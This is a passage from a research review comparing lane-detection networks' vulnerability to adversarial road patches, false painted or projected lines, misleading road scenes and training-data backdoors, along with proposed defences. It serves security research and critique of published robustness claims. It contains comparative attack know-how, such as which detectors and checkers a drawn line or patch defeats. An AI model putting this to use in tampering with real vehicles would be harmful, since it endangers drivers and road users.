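We can put a rough limit on this effect by assuming that every targeted attack succeeded on the recordings where SCNN, UltraFast or LaneATT had failed unattacked, and only because the detector was already unsteady. Without those recordings, the targeted success rates fall to about 68% for SCNN, 67% for UltraFast and 72% for LaneATT. PolyLaneNet's rate is between 45% and 50% without the one recording where it failed unattacked. It is still the lowest of the four, but with only 28 to 38 cases left for each detector, much of the difference could be chance.

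Before retraining, the car drove almost equally well with all four detectors in the one-second test when there was no patch. PolyLaneNet's lead in this test is more convincing than the lead on the highway because it can't come from differences in driving without a patch, but it is also the lead that retraining removed.

### Is robustness the price of accuracy?

If Sato and Chen are right that accuracy trades off against robustness, improving a lane detector's accuracy on ordinary roads would generally make the detector easier to attack.

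PolyLaneNet's results before and after retraining fit this description, but LaneATT's do not. After retraining, LaneATT's accuracy rose by four points and its deviation without an attack fell by a third, but its deviation under attack stayed almost the same.

The differences between the detectors are even harder to explain by accuracy. After retraining, all four had an accuracy of 92% or 93%, yet their average deviation under attack ranged from 0.52 m to 0.71 m, so something else must explain the difference between SCNN and LaneATT.

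PolyLaneNet may have been robust at first partly because it had not learned to follow the lane lines on these roads closely. This narrower explanation fits better, and it gives no reason to expect that a more accurate lane detector must be more vulnerable.

### Did Tesla and comma.ai choose resistant designs?

In Sato and Chen's tests, the drawn line achieved its targeted result least often against PolyLaneNet and SCNN. They classify openpilot's model with PolyLaneNet and the Tesla Model S detector with SCNN, and write in the workshop paper that the industry's use of these two types is probably the result of careful design.

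Coincidence is a good explanation. Two of the four designs count as resistant by this measure, so two companies choosing at random would both pick a resistant one a quarter of the time.

The dates also make a deliberate choice unlikely. Both the Tesla software and the openpilot version in the attack studies predate UltraFast and LaneATT, which appeared in 2020. When Tesla built its detector, labelling pixels was the obvious approach, given its success in the 2017 TuSimple challenge. Sato and Chen themselves say that openpilot uses curve fitting because it needs little computation and can run on a device similar to a smartphone.

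They cite no statement from either company that resistance to attack influenced the choice. In the same paper, they say they know of no production system with a defence against adversarial attacks.

PolyLaneNet's apparent resistance to drawn lines is also doubtful, because it appeared only when the attacker searched for lines on PolyLaneNet itself. When each detector faces the set of lines most effective against it, untargeted attacks succeed 95% of the time against LaneATT, 93% against UltraFast, 90% against PolyLaneNet and 83% against SCNN. By this measure, PolyLaneNet is among the vulnerable detectors, and SCNN is only somewhat more resistant.

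Attacks succeeded against both products, and openpilot's output format differed so much from PolyLaneNet's that one model's results are weak evidence about the other's.

### How the ranking entered later papers

The 2021 preprint doesn't provide enough evidence for Wu and colleagues' statement that research has proved curve-based detectors more robust. It covers only one curve-based detector, and its transfer results show that some of the attacks on that detector were weak. Wu and colleagues also don't mention the retraining results, which appeared in 2022, a year before their paper.

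Unlike Wu and colleagues, *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026) describes anchor-based and row-wise detectors as generally more stable than curve-based ones, because small changes in a curve's parameters can have a large effect. But the paper is about matching detected lanes to a planned route and doesn't involve attacks, so it doesn't directly contradict them.

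Sato and Chen's highway test gives little support to this view as a general rule for driving, because PolyLaneNet had the lowest failure rate of the four detectors when there was no attack.

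## Tests of other and newer lane detectors

Sato and Chen attacked only one network of each kind, so their comparison doesn't show how much vulnerability can vary between networks of the same kind. Later studies partly answer that question and test kinds of detector that the comparison left out. But most use either a weaker attack than the dirty road patch or misleading scenes that were not computed to fool a particular detector.

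### Four networks that label pixels

*Highway Hijackers* (Blazevic, Toch and Basic, 2024) tested attacks on ResNet-50, ERFNet, RESA and SCNN in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. All four detectors label pixels, so the study can show how much vulnerability varies among detectors with the same kind of output, but not whether pixel labels are safer than curves or anchors.

ResNet-50 is usually the backbone of a larger network, but here it labelled the images by itself. SCNN and RESA used the same backbone and added a stage that passes information across the image. ERFNet is a compact network designed to label images quickly. All four were trained on the CULane dataset, which does not include the simulated roads.

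The driving software took points from each network's probability maps, converted them to a view from above and fitted a second-degree polynomial to each line. It then steered left or right by a fixed amount, depending on which side of the image centre the middle of the lane was on. If it found no lines, the car braked, and this rule greatly affected the results.

The attacker chose a false probability map that should make the car steer right, then adjusted the patch to bring the network's output closer to that map. In one version, the patch stayed at a fixed place at the bottom of every camera image, which requires access to the camera stream. In the other, the patch lay on the simulated road, so its size and position in the image changed as the car approached at up to 100 km/h.

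An attack succeeded if the car left the road, or if the software found fewer than two lane lines in more than half of the last 20 simulation steps.

| Network | Success, patch in the camera stream | Success, patch on the road | E2E-LD with the patch on the road, unattacked → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERFNet | 99% | 21% | 0.05 → 2.71 m |
| SCNN | 100% | 48% | 0.01 → 0.06 m |
| RESA | 100% | 67% | 0.22 → 1.64 m |
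| ResNet-50 | 95% | 98% | 0.20 → 0.00 m |

With the patch on the road, success against pixel-labelling networks ranged from 21% to 98%. In Sato and Chen's highway test, the white-box patch's targeted success against four different output formats ranged only from 48% to 78%. The two studies define success differently, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the wide spread among pixel-labelling networks is a strong reason not to treat SCNN's results as typical of them.

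The deviations suggest almost the opposite ranking. ResNet-50 has the smallest deviation even though the attack nearly always succeeded against it. Every successful attack on ResNet-50 or SCNN kept the network from finding usable lines, so the car braked to a stop near the middle of its lane. ERFNet and RESA detected false lines, as the attacker intended, and the car drove off the road.

The average deviation of 2.71 m for ERFNet probably includes only the successful attacks. If it included all the runs, the car would have had to stray about 13 m on average in the successful attacks.

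Blazevic and colleagues warn that E2E-LD is a poor measure when a detector finds no lines at all. This failure would also differ for a driver from following false lines, because a system can detect that it has found no lines but may give no warning when it follows false ones. In Sato and colleagues' tests, openpilot's lane departure warning did not alert the driver.

### Does passing information across the image help?

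ResNet-50, RESA and SCNN share a backbone, so this study comes closer than any other so far to testing the effect of SCNN's message passing. The patch on the road succeeded 98% of the time against ResNet-50 alone, 67% against RESA and 48% against SCNN. These results suggest that message passing may make a detector less vulnerable, but there are several reasons not to rely on them.

Blazevic and colleagues adjusted the attack on SCNN for only 250 rounds, compared with 500 for the other detectors, which may explain SCNN's advantage over RESA. The attacks on RESA and ResNet-50 had the same number of rounds, so this doesn't affect the gap between those two.

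The networks also weren't compared on exactly the same roads, because the researchers generated 100 scenarios but counted, for each network, only those it completed without an attack. ResNet-50's rate of 98.33% is consistent with 59 successes in 60 scenarios, and SCNN's 47.50% with 19 in 40 or 38 in 80. If harder roads were excluded for one network but not another, that alone could shift the rates.

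The attack had its lowest success rate on ERFNet, even though ERFNet lacks the extra stage that SCNN and RESA have. Blazevic and colleagues suspect that the attack on ERFNet depends more on where the patch appears in the image. The other version of the attack, in which the patch never moved in the image, supports this because it succeeded 99% of the time.

The attacker computed the patch on the road from a single frame of an earlier drive, so it did not account for how steering would change the camera's view. Sato and colleagues had already shown with openpilot how much this weakens an attack. ERFNet's 21% may therefore mostly reflect a patch that worked from one viewpoint and failed from the others.

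SCNN is the only detector tested in both the Graz study and Sato and Chen's. In Sato and Chen's highway test, the white-box patch attack on SCNN succeeded in 98% of cases, about twice the rate in the Graz study. The two studies used different training images, attacks and definitions of success, so the Graz study's ranking of its four networks neither confirms nor contradicts Sato and Chen's ranking.

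A later study of the same four networks, *Securing the Lane* (2025), found that Gaussian noise and adversarial training (training on attacked images) significantly reduced attack success without lowering accuracy. If such defenses help some networks more than others, a ranking of undefended networks may not hold once defenses are added.

### Shadows, tyre marks and other misleading scenes

*LanEvil* includes more kinds of detector, but none of its disturbances is an attack. The researchers used the CARLA simulator to build road scenes with misleading features, such as fence shadows, repaired cracks, tyre marks and reflections on wet asphalt. In this part of the study, they rendered each scene with and without the feature and scored the detectors with the TuSimple measures, without having a car drive through the scene.

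All the detectors were trained on the same 40,000 simulated images, none of which contained these features. All used a ResNet-18 backbone except SCNN, which used VGG-16. This makes the comparison better controlled than Sato and Chen's, in which the backbones differed.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expanded the benchmark and added two detectors, CLRNet and LaneFormer. They describe both as anchor-based designs that use transformer-style reasoning to take in more of the scene. Their figures for the original five detectors are identical to the 2024 ones, so they aren't an independent repeat of the first test.

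The table gives averages over all the misleading features. GANet is a keypoint detector, which finds points on the lane markings and groups them into lines.

| Detector | Kind of output | Accuracy without the features | Points lost | F1 without the features | Points lost | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Pixel labels | 69.4% | 4.1 | 49.2% | 11.5 | 23% |
| UltraFast | One cell per row | 69.9% | 4.4 | 31.7% | 8.1 | 26% |
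| CLRNet | Anchors | 88.2% | 4.7 | 83.4% | 9.5 | 11% |
| LaneFormer | Anchors | 90.0% | 5.3 | 86.1% | 10.4 | 12% |
| LaneATT | Anchors | 78.9% | 5.3 | 53.8% | 10.9 | 20% |
| BézierLaneNet | Curves | 75.5% | 5.5 | 48.0% | 8.5 | 18% |
| GANet | Keypoints | 88.1% | 7.5 | 83.3% | 14.6 | 18% |

The researchers highlight that SCNN lost the least accuracy and GANet the most, but a detector that already misses many lines has fewer correct detections to lose. UltraFast lost the fewest points of F1 but the largest share of its original score. Although GANet lost the most points, its F1 on the misleading scenes was still 68.6%, higher than SCNN, UltraFast, LaneATT or BézierLaneNet achieved on the clean ones. GANet is therefore a better choice than those four for such roads, despite its larger loss.

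The strength of the disturbance mattered more than the choice of detector. In the original benchmark, the mildest features lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average and the most severe by 19.1, while the detectors' average losses differed by only 3.5 points. Deeper backbones tended to improve both accuracy and robustness, which is another reason not to attribute small differences to the output format.

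SCNN lost slightly less accuracy than UltraFast, and UltraFast less than LaneATT. Sato and Chen found the same order in how far cars using these detectors deviated on average under the white-box patch. However, the three accuracy losses differ by only 1.3 points, and the order by F1 is different.

BézierLaneNet outputs smooth curves, as PolyLaneNet does, but shadows lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, nearly twice SCNN's drop of 5.0. A smooth output evidently doesn't guarantee much protection against misleading marks on the road. This is weak evidence about steering, though, because PolyLaneNet steered better in Sato and Chen's tests than its image accuracy suggested.

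### What these scenes reveal about patches

Using the same scenes for every detector avoids one of the main problems with Sato and Chen's comparison, which is that a detector can look robust just because the search for its weak points went badly, as the search for drawn lines did with PolyLaneNet.

The same feature limits what the results can show about attacks. If an ordinary tyre mark misleads a detector, that is evidence of a real weakness, because an attacker could paint one. A good result is much less informative, just as LaneATT's good scores in shadow were a poor guide to its performance under attack.

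*LanEvil* also contains a direct sign that the two kinds of robustness differ. The researchers trained LaneATT and UltraFast on images with small computed changes. This method, called adversarial training, is a standard defence against attacks, but it lowered the detectors' accuracy on the misleading scenes by an average of 1.45 points. Mixing in image regions that had previously drawn a network's attention away from the lanes raised accuracy by 3.76 points. The ranking of detectors under shadows and tyre marks therefore may not hold under patches.

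The researchers also ran openpilot in eight of the simulated scenes. Road damage, which includes tyre marks and repairs, had reduced the five detectors' accuracy by only about 2.5 points, less than any other category. Yet with openpilot it produced a deviation of more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds in 92% of frames, and in one scene with tyre marks the car hit a wall. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because openpilot wasn't among the detectors scored on images, but the difference is another reason to measure where the car goes.

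Simulation may also understate the problem. The researchers tested a LaneATT model trained on TuSimple on 1,400 photographs of real roads, comparing scenes with misleading features to normal ones. Accuracy fell by 13.6 points in shadow and 7.5 points on damaged roads, compared with 6.6 and 2.4 points for LaneATT in the main simulated test. The two LaneATT models also differed in backbone size and training images, so the gap may not be due to the setting alone.

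### Backdoors in the same four detectors

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, planted backdoors in SCNN, UltraFast, LaneATT and PolyLaneNet by tampering with up to 100 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images. Two traffic cones in a particular arrangement then triggered a false lane, and the researchers measured the error as the angle between the true and predicted driving directions. When they mislabelled the images, UltraFast had the smallest average error, at 18.5°, compared with 23.1° for SCNN, 24.0° for PolyLaneNet and 25.7° for LaneATT. They then hid the tampering in images that looked normal until software shrank them for training. With this method, UltraFast had the largest error when the attack aimed to make a left-hand bend look like a right-hand one (30.3°), and SCNN had the largest in the opposite case (34.9°).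 No design was consistently safer, and some of the differences may come from image handling, because UltraFast shrinks its images with a different function from the other three. As with other backdoor attacks, the results provide little evidence about untampered networks.

### A second network that checks the lines

A manufacturer could also leave the lane detector unchanged and check its output separately. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) built a small network that classifies each reported line as real or not.

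The software first fits a polynomial to the reported line. At each point along the curve, it cuts a narrow strip of the image across the line, turns the strip level and stacks it on the others. This produces a 128-by-40-pixel image in which any lane line should run straight up the middle, even where the road bends. If there is no marking under the reported line, the middle of the image should show mostly asphalt.

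Xu and colleagues trained the checker on real lines from TuSimple and on false ones that start on a real line and veer away with distance. A road patch that bends the detected lane tends to produce the same shape.

The tests of the checker used LaneNet, a detector that labels pixels. One attack made tiny changes anywhere in the image. Another used a patch of fixed size, like a sticker on the lens. A third used a patch that shrank with distance, as a sheet about 3 feet square on the road would. The table shows the share of false lines that the checker missed.

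| Attack | Attacker ignores the checker | Attacker also targets the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes across the image | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Patch of fixed size | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Patch on the road | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The checker wrongly rejected 4% to 5% of real lines. At 20 frames a second, it would reject each real line about once a second, so a car would have to combine the decisions from several frames. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the checker missed 9.9% of false lines from the adapted road patch and 49.6% of those from the adapted whole-image attack.

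Xu and colleagues tested the defence against an attack adapted to it, a test many proposed defences never face, but the attack was limited. Cutting and turning the strips has no usable gradient, so the attacker first had to mislead LaneNet and then separately alter the pixels around the false line to get it past the checker. Repeating the two steps up to four times weakened the attack, and the checker missed 4.4% of false lines instead of 9.8%. The two steps probably interfered with each other. An attack that optimized both goals together might do considerably better, and Xu and colleagues recommend designing one.

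The patch results are also limited because the patches changed LaneNet's output only close to where they lay, so they couldn't produce the complete false lines that the attacker wanted. To make these tests more stable, the researchers gave the checker the attacker's intended line instead of the one LaneNet reported. This line may be easier to reject than one a detector has been misled into reporting, because it crosses road that the patch barely affected.

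LaneNet's local response means a detector that labels pixels can confine a patch's damage to a small area, at least when the patch is much smaller than Sato and Chen's.

Nobody appears to have tested the checker against a full-size dirty road patch. The limit on the patch's brightness might make it harder to paint a convincing false line under the checker's strips. A drawn line would be harder for the checker to catch, because real white paint would run along the line the detector reports. A checker that examines only the strip around that line would have little basis for rejecting it.

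Xu and colleagues say their results should apply to other lane detectors, since the checker needs only the image and the lines the detector reports. This is plausible, but they tested only LaneNet. They also don't settle what a car should do after the checker rejects a line. The checker added about 3 milliseconds per frame, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

### Keypoint, 3D and bird's-eye-view detectors

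Many newer lane detectors predict where the lines are in three dimensions instead of in the camera image. *GLane3D* (2025), for example, finds keypoints in 3D and predicts which of them connect to form a line. Others start from 3D anchors or curves, so designs based on points, anchors and curves all exist in 3D too.

No published study appears to test a 3D lane detector against a road patch or a drawn line. Blazevic and colleagues suggest testing two of them, BEV-LaneDet and LaneCPP, in future work. No published study appears to test patches against LaneFormer or a keypoint detector such as GANet either.

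Three-dimensional output might not make a patch less effective, since the openpilot versions that Sato and colleagues successfully attacked also gave lane line positions in metres rather than image coordinates.

Attacks on related systems offer some evidence, but they target object detection rather than lane detection. Bird's-eye-view models combine images from several cameras into one map of the surroundings, which might help if only one camera sees the disturbance. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), a computed pattern on a vehicle cut the detection scores of two such models, BEVFormer-base from 0.618 to 0.191 and CVT from 0.609 to 0.307. The attack worked even when more than one camera saw the vehicle.

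Further training on 500 camouflaged examples restored the scores under attack to 0.615 for BEVFormer-base and 0.567 for CVT, although CVT had scored higher before this training. The recovery may not last if an attacker computes a new pattern against the retrained models.

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) is closer to the road patch in form, since it uses patterns that resemble the road surface. But it attacks camera-based 3D object detectors, to make them report objects that aren't there. These two studies make it unlikely that working in 3D is a defence in itself, but they don't show whether a 3D lane detector would do better or worse than LaneATT or SCNN.

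### False lines projected in front of small cars

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested physical vehicles, but only small research cars moving at 1 to 2 m/s. Each car used a ResNet-18 that predicts a single point in the image for the car to steer towards instead of detecting lane lines.

A projector cast false lane lines onto the road for the last eight seconds of each 13-second run. The projection caused large steering deviations without slowing the computer down. The researchers also computed small changes to the camera image inside the car's software, which an attacker could make only after breaking into the vehicle.

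The projected lines resemble the drawn-line attack, except that the attacker didn't search for the most damaging position. The test is evidence that a false line, seen through a real camera on a moving car, can mislead a network that doesn't output lane lines. It involved one network design and no printed patch, so it can't help rank the lane detectors.

### Which kinds of detector have faced which attacks

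The table names the detectors tested in each category, and a dash means there appears to be no published test. The last column covers only Han and colleagues' study. Some of the patch tests are much weaker than others. The Graz researchers computed each road patch from a single frame, and Xu and colleagues tested LaneNet only on still images.

| Kind of output | Computed patch | Drawn, projected or sunlit false line | Shadows, marks and similar scenes | Backdoor |
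|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel labels | SCNN, ResNet-50, ERFNet, RESA, LaneNet | SCNN, Tesla's 2018 detector, TwinLiteNet, HybridNets | SCNN | SCNN |
| One cell per row | UltraFast | UltraFast | UltraFast | UltraFast |
| Anchors | LaneATT | LaneATT, CLRerNet | LaneATT, CLRNet, LaneFormer | LaneATT |
| Curves | PolyLaneNet | PolyLaneNet | BézierLaneNet | PolyLaneNet |
| Lane lines and a driving path | Openpilot 0.5.9, 0.6.6 and 0.7.0 | Openpilot | Openpilot | – |
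| Keypoints | – | – | GANet | – |
| Lane lines in 3D | – | – | – | – |
| A single steering point | – | Nguyen and colleagues' small cars | – | – |
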